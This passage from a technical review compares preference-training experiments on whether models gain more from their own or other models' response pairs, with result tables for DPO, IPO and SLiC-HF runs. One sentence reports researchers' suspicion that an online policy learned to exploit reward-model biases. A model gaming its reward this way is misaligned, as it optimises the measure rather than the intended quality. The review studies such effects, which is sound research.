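The best run trained on the model's own samples beat the direct run by 3.3 points, but the same ranking model labelled its training pairs and judged the test. The run labelled by the reward model lacked that advantage and finished half a point behind the direct run. Some of the gain from using the ranking model's labels could be genuine, since the ranking model agreed with human labels slightly more often than the reward model did (73.2% against 71.3%). Either way, the result in this experiment depended more on which model labelled the pairs than on which model wrote them.

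The direct run was less stable. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, even though the loss fell as expected, whereas the runs on the checkpoint's own samples settled. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the other models' summaries were too unlike the checkpoint's. They reached 82.92% by using the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint during training, so training for a fixed number of steps might have given a worse result. Their human evaluation covered sample-rank models but not the direct one.

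Who wrote the summaries seemed to matter more when the researchers dropped the preference loss and fine-tuned only on good summaries. Training on the preferred summaries from OpenAI's comparisons gave a win rate of 51.7%, while training on the checkpoint's own best summaries, as chosen by the reward model, gave 63.2%. However, the checkpoint's summaries were the best of eight samples, while OpenAI's were only the better of two.

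### The gap between online and offline training

Two papers from 2024 encouraged training a model on its own responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that a model's own responses, even when far from ideal, are better training material than other models' responses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues had the current model write new pairs throughout training while a stronger language model labelled them.

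Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked why online training does better when both kinds of training start from the same preference data. They used T5 models and the IPO loss on four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The experiment worked as follows:

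1. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which stood in for people, relabelled every released pair.
2. The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. The online run first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs. The policy then wrote new pairs as it trained, and this smaller preference model labelled them.
4. The golden model compared each trained policy's responses with those of a strong baseline.

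The online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

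| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of response | Save the pairs from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The released responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Slightly better than the SFT checkpoint, but still a low win rate |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
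| The loss compares two responses instead of imitating one | Use a loss closer to SFT | The gap remained |
| The policies are too small | Train larger ones | The gap remained |

In the shuffling test, training offline on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling keeps every pair, but the model no longer trains on each one at the stage when it was generated. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did a lot. The pairs therefore had to be close to what the current model would write, but they did not have to match it exactly.

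The second test is the most relevant to using a stronger model's pairs. The final online policy wrote much better responses than the SFT checkpoint, and the golden model labelled them, yet training on them barely helped. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the theory of offline methods fails here because it assumes the model that generated the data gives every response some probability. Another possible reason is that two responses from one highly trained policy differ in ways that have little to do with the SFT checkpoint's mistakes. Pairs written by a model close to the SFT checkpoint did improve offline training.

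Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their starting checkpoint on all the responses in each preference dataset, both chosen and rejected, so it began much closer to the released pairs than an arbitrary new base model would. The gap they found is therefore probably due more to the policy's movement during training than to the pairs having been written by someone else, whereas a rerun on a new base model can suffer from both.

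Later evidence on continual sampling is less encouraging. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) adapted Guo and colleagues' method to EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual European model, and tested it on Danish tasks. DPO on a fixed set of the model's own samples gained about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. They suspect that the online policy learned to exploit biases in the reward model. The online run used only 16 samples per prompt, compared with 64 for the fixed set, and covered one language, so they call the result suggestive.

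### Own and released pairs by type of task

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept the DPO loss fixed and changed only the source of the pairs. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, on prompts from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. The off-policy pairs were the datasets' own. For the on-policy pairs, each checkpoint wrote the responses before training, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model marked the best and worst. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

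| Checkpoint and prompts | Before DPO | Released pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 |

The difference is less than one point in every row. Li and Khashabi argue that opposite effects cancel out in these averages. When they split the AlpacaEval prompts by subject, Llama's own pairs did better than the released UltraFeedback pairs by 5.7 points on maths and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Response length did not explain the pattern. They conclude that on-policy pairs work better for tasks with a checkable answer and off-policy pairs for tasks where people reasonably want different things.

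The split leaves few prompts in each category. Even a category with 200 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts would have a standard error of about three points on each score. The maths and coding results are therefore more convincing than the other two.

Response quality could also produce this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is probably better at maths and code than the older, weaker models in UltraFeedback's pool, so its own pairs may have helped on those subjects because they contained more correct answers. On creative writing, the pool's variety may have mattered more. An equal mix of the two sources beat either source alone in all four rows, which is consistent with each supplying something the other lacks.

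### How much the quality of each side matters

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied response quality. They also used the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, with 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they collected five responses from existing sources, scored them with the Skywork reward model, and ranked them. They could then change the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed, or the reverse. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are averages over three runs.

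| Chosen response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

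This is strong evidence that quality matters when all the pairs come from other models. It doesn't show that distance is unimportant, because stronger models presumably wrote more of the best responses, so changing the quality tier also changed who wrote the data.

A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Pan and colleagues had the checkpoint write enough of the rejected responses to make 10% or 20% of the data on-policy, while keeping the average quality of the chosen responses unchanged. With good chosen responses, the 10% mix raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 80.8 to 82.2. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. With poor chosen responses, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.9 points.

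The score of 39.4 is higher than every off-policy score in the table, including those for all four grades of rejected response. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from the quality of the rejected responses, and more plausibly comes from who wrote them. Pan and colleagues did not go beyond 20% on-policy data, citing reports that heavy use of it can make training unstable, so they have no result for a checkpoint trained only on its own pairs.

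### When different models write the two sides

Pan and colleagues also derive a formula that explains why it matters which model wrote which side. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

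If one model writes both responses and a judge sorts them into chosen and rejected, the writer's own probabilities cancel in the ratio of chosen to rejected probability, leaving only the odds that the response beats a fresh sample from the same model. If model A writes every chosen response and model B every rejected one, the ratio is $\mu_A/\mu_B$, which includes every difference in how the two models write. If a style of response is twice as common from A as from B, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the exact minimiser multiplies the odds of that style by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, whether or not the style is any better. Real runs stop well short of the exact minimiser but move in this direction.

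In one common setup, the chosen responses come from a fixed outside source and the current model writes the rejected ones throughout training. Pan and colleagues prove that for small $\beta$ this is nearly the same as fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for drift. A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradients of the log-probabilities of its own samples average out to zero, which leaves the push towards the chosen responses. In their UltraFeedback test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8. Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem to support their finding that online DPO didn't help in Danish, but the theorem assumes fixed chosen responses, whereas their online run scored fresh samples from the model.

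Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied mixed pairs in safety training. They fine-tuned six base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, then ran DPO on each with pairs from several sources, always for the same 10,000 prompts. Each model's average score on five general benchmarks varied by no more than two percentage points across sources. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which brief preference training may hardly affect, so the similar scores are weak evidence of how the sources compare on the quality of written answers.

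The safety results differed much more. All six models were safest after training on pairs they had written themselves, labelled by a reward model. They were least safe when the trained model had written only the rejected responses and the chosen ones came from a stronger model or from people's selections in the original dataset. Training on pairs from a pool of models, or on the original dataset's pairs, gave results in between.

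The result for the original pairs is hard to explain by distance alone. The trained models had written neither side of these pairs, yet they did better than mixed pairs, which were half on-policy. The models had already seen some of the same safety dataset during SFT, which would have reduced the mismatch. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that the model can lower the loss on mixed pairs by learning who wrote each response. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the GPT-4o pairs. A simple linear classifier could separate the two sides almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps.

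They could not identify the telltale feature. Matching average lengths, removing stray formatting and matching the two responses' relevance each failed to solve the problem. Changing the source also changed the labelling, because they counted the outside response in the mixed pairs as better without asking a judge. Some of the harm may therefore come from the missing judge.

### A stronger writer under the same judge

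Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of sources in the InCo-DPO paper. For each prompt, they drew five responses from either the checkpoint itself or the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In both cases, the reward model ArmoRM picked the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. The judge, number of samples and selection rule stayed the same, and one model wrote both sides of every pair.

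The Mistral SFT checkpoint improved more with Qwen's pairs than with its own. Wang and colleagues chose this checkpoint because it had received little training after pretraining, and they argue that distribution shift matters less for such a model. Two models with much more instruction training did better with their own pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Trained model and prompts | Outside writer | Before DPO | Outside pairs | Own pairs |
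|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, Infinity-Preference | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.3-70B | 47.9 | 65.9 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, UltraFeedback | Athene-70B | 47.9 | 57.2 | 68.4 |

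On UltraFeedback prompts, training on Qwen's pairs gave Llama about 95% of the gain it got from its own pairs, and gave Gemma about 87%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Llama scored almost the same with either set of pairs (35.1 and 35.2). Off-policy pairs from a good source can therefore give a model most of the gain it would get from its own pairs.

The source of the pairs does need to suit the model being trained. Athene-70B is also a large, capable model, but its pairs gave Gemma less than half the gain. Replacing Qwen's pairs with Athene's lowered the score by 8.6 points, more than three times the drop from replacing Gemma's own pairs with Qwen's. The label "off-policy" is too broad to predict a result like this. Athene's average reward or consistency weight might have explained it, but the published comparison does not include either.

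Wang and colleagues write that on-policy pairs always did better for Gemma, but in their results the smaller Gemma-2-2B scored 50.7 with Qwen's pairs and 50.4 with its own. A smaller model has more to gain from better responses, so a shift toward Qwen's pairs makes sense, although the 0.3-point difference is well within the noise.

### A weaker writer in seven languages

*CROCO* tests the opposite case, in which the outside writer is weaker. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 instructions, translated them from English into six other European languages, and had EuroLLM-9B write 64 responses to each. A Skywork reward model scored the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. They then repeated the procedure with aya-3B, a multilingual model a third of the size,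 and trained EuroLLM-9B on aya-3B's pairs.

The scores below are averages over reading, knowledge and reasoning tasks from the EuroEval benchmark. "One" means training on pairs in the language tested, and "all" means training on all seven languages together.

| Language | Before DPO | Own, one | aya-3B's, one | Own, all | aya-3B's, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
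| German | 47.4 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| English | 56.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| French | 52.2 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Italian | 54.3 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 67.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the contrast as sharp and conclude that the gap comes from where the pairs originated, not from the quality of the data. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Training on EuroLLM's own pairs improved on the starting model in ten of the fourteen settings, and training on aya-3B's pairs did so in seven, with one tie. Compared with each other, EuroLLM's own pairs gave the higher score in ten settings and aya-3B's in four, and the average difference was 0.4 points.

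Some of the largest changes come from single datasets. Training on the model's own pairs raised the score on the Italian version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 9.4 points, which explains most of the 3.6-point Italian gain. It also lowered the score on one Spanish knowledge test by 10.3 points. The Danish result in favour of aya-3B comes almost entirely from an 11-point rise on one test of word meanings. When one score changes this much and the others barely change, the cause looks more like an oddity of the test than a broad change in ability.

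Even if the gap is real, the experiment can't show that it comes from which model wrote the pairs. The reward model gave aya-3B's responses lower scores in every language, so its pairs were worse as well as more distant from EuroLLM. Zhang and colleagues also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7. A low temperature makes repeated samples more alike, which probably left less difference between aya-3B's chosen and rejected responses. They claim that the effect appears whichever model supplies the off-policy data, but they tested only one such model.

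### Separating quality from distance

Changing which model writes the responses usually changes both their quality and their distance from the model being trained. Separating the two effects requires pairs that match on one and differ on the other, and the InCo-DPO paper contains some. Besides pairs from Gemma and from Qwen, Wang and colleagues made two hybrid sets. In one, Gemma paraphrased Qwen's responses. In the other, Qwen wrote the first few tokens and Gemma continued from there. For each set, they report the average ArmoRM reward and the adjusted consistency weight, which is higher for text closer to what Gemma would write.

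| Who wrote the responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| Gemma, rewriting Qwen's responses | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 |
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| Qwen for a few tokens, then Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |

The first two rows have the same reward, and the set closer to Gemma scored 2.6 points higher. The last two have almost the same consistency weight, and the set with the higher reward scored 3.5 points higher. Both distance and quality therefore seem to matter, and in the middle two rows their effects appear to cancel out.

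Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings for the continuation hybrid but used another group's recommended settings for Gemma's own pairs, which could explain part of the 3.5-point difference. The standard error of a win rate near 68% on 805 prompts is about 1.6 points, so neither difference is certain. Average reward is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on a single reward model and covers all the responses, not just the chosen ones.

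Neither who wrote the pairs nor their quality is enough to explain the results across these experiments. The Mistral checkpoint did not do better with its own pairs, as it should have if provenance alone decided the outcome. Quality alone doesn't decide it either, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did not do better with Qwen's pairs, which had higher average rewards, and Tang and colleagues' T5 policies did not gain from the responses of a much better policy. Pan and colleagues also saw a clear gain when the checkpoint wrote some of the rejected responses, although the quality of the chosen ones was unchanged.

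*CROCO* and the InCo-DPO paper therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The provenance and quality explanations both predict that EuroLLM's own pairs should beat those of a smaller, lower-scoring model, so that result doesn't distinguish between them. The InCo-DPO comparisons are more informative because the other model was stronger, so provenance and quality favour different pairs. They suggest that a checkpoint gains most from another model's pairs when its own responses are poor, and that the advantage shrinks or reverses as its responses improve. This pattern comes from only a few checkpoints, which also differ in family and earlier training.

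Zhang and colleagues could test whether it matters which model wrote the pairs by training aya-3B on EuroLLM's higher-scoring pairs, which they already have. If aya-3B still did better with its own pairs, that would be evidence that provenance matters. If it did better with EuroLLM's, the original gap would look more like a difference in quality.

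## Experiments that keep the pairs and change the trained model

The closest evidence on reruns comes from studies that train several checkpoints on the same pairs. These studies bear on three questions, which are easy to confuse:

1. Does training on the pairs still improve the model over its own starting checkpoint?
2. Is the gain about as large as it was on the original model?
3. Do datasets and losses keep their order, so that the best choice for one base is also the best for another?

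Loss functions can keep the same ranking on a new base model without reproducing the published gain. This would happen if, for example, each one improved the new model by half as much as it improved the original.

### UltraFeedback pairs on five checkpoints

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran the fullest comparison of this kind. They trained five checkpoints on the same pairs of UltraFeedback responses, and also trained each checkpoint on pairs it had generated. The second set of runs shows whether a checkpoint that gained little from the UltraFeedback pairs could have gained more from other pairs.

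The five checkpoints had very different training histories. Meta had already put Llama-3-8B-Instruct through SFT and preference training. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, a public set of conversations. The other three are smaller or older base models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which the researchers fine-tuned on UltraChat for one epoch.

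The experiment had four steps:

1. Take the binarised version of UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, and replace GPT-4's preferences with those of PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters.
2. Have each checkpoint write two responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and let PairRM choose between them.
3. Run DPO for one epoch on either set of pairs, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $\beta = 0.01$.
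4. Run a second round from each resulting model, again with either source. The model from the first round becomes the new reference and writes the new on-policy pairs.

Because of the relabelling, the judge stays the same when the source changes, and these runs reuse UltraFeedback's responses but not its published preferences. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round.

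| Starting checkpoint | Before DPO | UltraFeedback pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 |
| Zephyr SFT | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.41 | 7.24 | 4.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Training on the same pairs raised Zephyr's score by 12.7 points and Llama-3's by only 3.1. Llama-3 was capable of a larger gain, since training on pairs of its own responses raised its score by 9.5. Sun and colleagues report in their ICLR 2026 abstract that on-policy data was three times as effective as the released pairs for Llama-3 and 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr.

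The other three models also scored higher with the released pairs than with their own, but their scores are so low that the differences mean less. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point for AlpacaEval 2 scores, and slightly less for the weakest models. Phi-2's gain of 0.16 is therefore no evidence of improvement, and Pythia's scores are too close together to show that either set of pairs harmed it. Only Zephyr and Llama-3 clearly improved with the released pairs, though Qwen may have too.

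The second round changed the picture for Zephyr but not for the others.

| Round one | Round two | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 | 9.27 | 2.51 |
| UltraFeedback | Own pairs | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 | 7.65 | 2.01 |
| Own pairs | UltraFeedback | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 | 7.08 | 2.79 |
| Own pairs | Own pairs | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 | 5.75 | 2.21 |

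After one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own pairs but only 3.0 from a second round on UltraFeedback. The pretrained base had not changed, so whether released pairs suit a model must depend partly on the training it has already had. Part of the contrast could come from repetition, though, because the second UltraFeedback round reuses pairs the model has already seen, while its own pairs contain new responses.

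### Two stages and a score to tell them apart

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely generates good responses, so it learns little from its own samples and benefits more from diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it generates good responses often enough to learn from them, and the quality of the pairs matters more. On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from injection to fine-tuning during its round on UltraFeedback.

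To decide which stage a checkpoint is in, they propose a boundary score:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the checkpoint and the two in the released pair.
2. Have the judge compare each of the checkpoint's responses with each of the released ones, which makes four comparisons.
3. Calculate the share of all comparisons that the checkpoint's responses win.

They recommend the released pairs if the share is below 0.5 and the checkpoint's own pairs if it is above 0.5. The formula printed in the paper has the released responses' wins in the numerator, but the algorithm and the reported scores make sense only if the numerator counts the wins of the checkpoint's own responses. They calculated the score on 2,000 held-out prompts, which took about 3.2% as much computation as one training epoch.

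| Boundary score | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| After a round on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| After a round on own pairs | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The derivation of the score starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, defined so that the judge's preferences follow its probabilities:

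$$P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\pi_G$ is proportional to $e^{r}$, so better responses are more probable. Sun and colleagues want to know whether the checkpoint or the pool that wrote the released pairs is closer to $\pi_G$. One could check how often each source's probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the judge. The pool's probabilities can't be computed, however, so they assume that each source always assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. Each source then ranks the two responses as the judge does exactly when its own response wins, so the test reduces to a win rate.

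This simplification removes the mismatch from the score. Two checkpoints could both score 0.4 even if one would often write the released responses and the other almost never would. The score compares only response quality as measured by PairRM. As the paper acknowledges, the same checkpoint could therefore be in the other stage with a better dataset or a different judge.

The score worked well as a practical rule, picking the better source for 14 of the 15 starting points in the DPO experiments. Nine of those starting points belong to the three weaker models, where the two sources differed by between 0.2 and 2.4 points. Any one of these differences could be chance, but all nine favour UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues formed the hypothesis from Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2. The models they added afterwards, Qwen and Pythia, never scored above 0.5, so neither tested the prediction that strong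 checkpoints do better with their own pairs, although the InCo-DPO results for Gemma-2-9B-it agree with it.

### Giving Llama-3's pairs to Zephyr

UltraFeedback's pairs differ from Zephyr's own in diversity, quality and the models that generated them. To separate these factors, Sun and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled the pairs with PairRM, and trained Zephyr on them. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in each pair come from the same model, as in on-policy data.

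| Pairs | Starting from the SFT checkpoint (8.12) | Starting after a round on UltraFeedback (20.77) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.77 | 23.77 |
| Written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.53 | 29.32 |
| Written by Zephyr | 13.70 | 33.28 |

In the first round, training Zephyr on Llama-3's pairs gave almost the same gain as training it on its own. Distance from the checkpoint can't explain this, since only Zephyr's own pairs were on-policy. Quality alone can't either, because Llama-3's responses were much better than Zephyr's. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, random Llama-3 responses had a length-corrected win rate of 58.8% against UltraFeedback's chosen responses, yet the UltraFeedback pairs improved Zephyr more than twice as much as Llama-3's pairs did.

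The paper attributes UltraFeedback's advantage to diversity, which it measures by the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. The gap varied widely during training on UltraFeedback but stayed near zero for both Llama-3's and Zephyr's pairs. "Diversity" may not be the best word for this, because UltraFeedback pairs responses from two different models and total log-probability also falls with length. A large gap could therefore reflect a contrast in length or style rather than a wider range of content. Zephyr's answers did lengthen after the UltraFeedback round, from an average of 824 characters to 1,903, compared with 1,278 after a round on its own pairs. A checkpoint that writes very short answers may simply need examples of fuller ones, which its own samples can't provide.

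In the second round the order reversed, and pairs from Llama-3, the stronger model, beat UltraFeedback's by 5.6 points. Zephyr's own pairs beat Llama-3's by another 4.0. That 4.0-point difference is the best candidate for an effect of mismatch in this experiment, but it has other possible causes. The two runs had almost the same raw win rate (37.0 with Llama-3's pairs and 36.9 with Zephyr's), so the difference appears only after the correction for length. PairRM may also have rated Zephyr's responses more highly by then, since they won 66% of their comparisons with UltraFeedback and Llama-3's won 62%.

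### Results that do not fit

With DPO, relying on the boundary score would have led to the wrong data source in only one case, Zephyr after a round on its own pairs. The score of 0.58 favoured more of Zephyr's own pairs, but these gave 5.5 points while UltraFeedback gave 8.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's samples, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to UltraFeedback's only 46% of the time. They are in effect overruling PairRM with a second judge after the result is known. GPT-4 Turbo's comparison was also harder for Zephyr because it used only UltraFeedback's chosen responses, whereas the boundary score includes the rejected ones.

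A more serious failure came when they replaced DPO with the SLiC-HF loss. The score still picked the better source for eight of nine starting points. The exception was Llama-3 after a round on UltraFeedback, where a further round on its own pairs cut the win rate from 28.9 to 12.7. With DPO, the same sequence had raised it to 40.6. The paper suggests that a difference between the two losses caused the drop. Mismatch is an unlikely cause, because the model had just written the pairs. Switching to on-policy pairs to make a rerun safer can therefore still produce a worse model.

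All five models also shared one learning rate and one $\beta$. This keeps the comparison simple, but the shared values may suit some models badly, particularly as the models range from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Phi-2 and Pythia's failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that UltraFeedback's pairs can't help them.

### Moving a checkpoint closer to the pairs

Those five checkpoints differed in size, family and earlier training all at once. Xu and colleagues had made a narrower change in 2024, keeping one base model, Llama-2-7B, and changing its fine-tuning before DPO to bring the model closer to the released pairs.

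They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with more than 30,000 comparisons and separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's official reward and cost models then scored the trained models' helpfulness and harmfulness. In the table, helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's developers.

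| Training of Llama-2-7B | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

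Xu and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller distribution shift. But imitating safe responses also teaches safety directly, before DPO begins. The paper later lists a Llama 2 SFT checkpoint with a safety rate of 52.1%, which is probably the one with the extra fine-tuning. If so, SFT alone accounts for about 10 of the 16 points, and DPO added 13.8 points from the original checkpoint and 19.7 from the adapted one. The adapted checkpoint would still gain more from DPO, but the difference would be 5.9 points rather than 16.4.

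The mismatch may also have been small to begin with. Ji and colleagues used Llama models fine-tuned on Alpaca to build the PKU-SafeRLHF release described earlier. If the same kind of model generated the responses in the version used here, the Alpaca checkpoint was already closely related to the model that generated the data. Further SFT on the safe responses would then have moved it towards the better responses in the data rather than towards unfamiliar text.

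Removing pairs had at least as large an effect as changing the checkpoint. Without the pairs of two unsafe responses, the model became safer and much more helpful. Without the pairs of two safe responses, it became safer still but lost the gain in helpfulness, as expected, because those were the pairs labelled for helpfulness.

The iterative DPO runs started from the adapted checkpoint and used a learned reward model as the judge. One round gave 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for training on the released pairs from the same checkpoint. Both the model that wrote the responses and the judge had changed, and helpfulness was lower, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data either.

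They also ran the methods on a second base model, which makes a small rerun:

| Base | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 46.5% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The gain and the order of the three methods both carried over almost unchanged. However, the DPO result for Llama 2 is the one in the table above that used both kinds of filtering. These figures therefore don't show how either base would respond to the full dataset, and 95.8% can't be compared with 55.4% to measure how much the choice of checkpoint matters. Llama 1 and Llama 2 are also closely related, and their safety rates are near the maximum, so this is an easy test of transfer.

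Training on existing pairs failed completely in a harder domain, competitive programming. Xu and colleagues ran DPO on Code Llama 34B with correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset. The share of test problems the model solved fell from 15.2% to zero, and it produced a lot of meaningless code. Replacing the dataset's programs with the model's own did not fix the problem, since iterative DPO reached only 3.2%. PPO raised the share from 15.2% to 22.4%.

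### Five datasets on eight models

Djuhera and colleagues tested whether the ranking of several datasets stays the same when the model changes. Their controlled comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, described earlier, used the five datasets below. TuluDPO is the Tulu 3 mixture. ORPO is a collection of about 44,000 pairs from other public datasets, made for the loss of the same name. HelpSteer has responses rated by people, and Code-Preference-Pairs matches working programs with copies that have deliberately inserted bugs. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

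| Preference dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

The top three datasets rank in the same order on both models, and only the bottom two change places. TuluDPO, which was curated for Llama-3.1, gave Llama a slightly larger gain than Qwen (3.9 points against 3.0). UltraFeedback gave Qwen the larger gain. Neither difference is large enough to show that either dataset suited one model better.

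The difference between the models is much larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, than in the averages. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs lowered Llama's ARC-Challenge score by almost ten points but did not lower Qwen's.

| Benchmark | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
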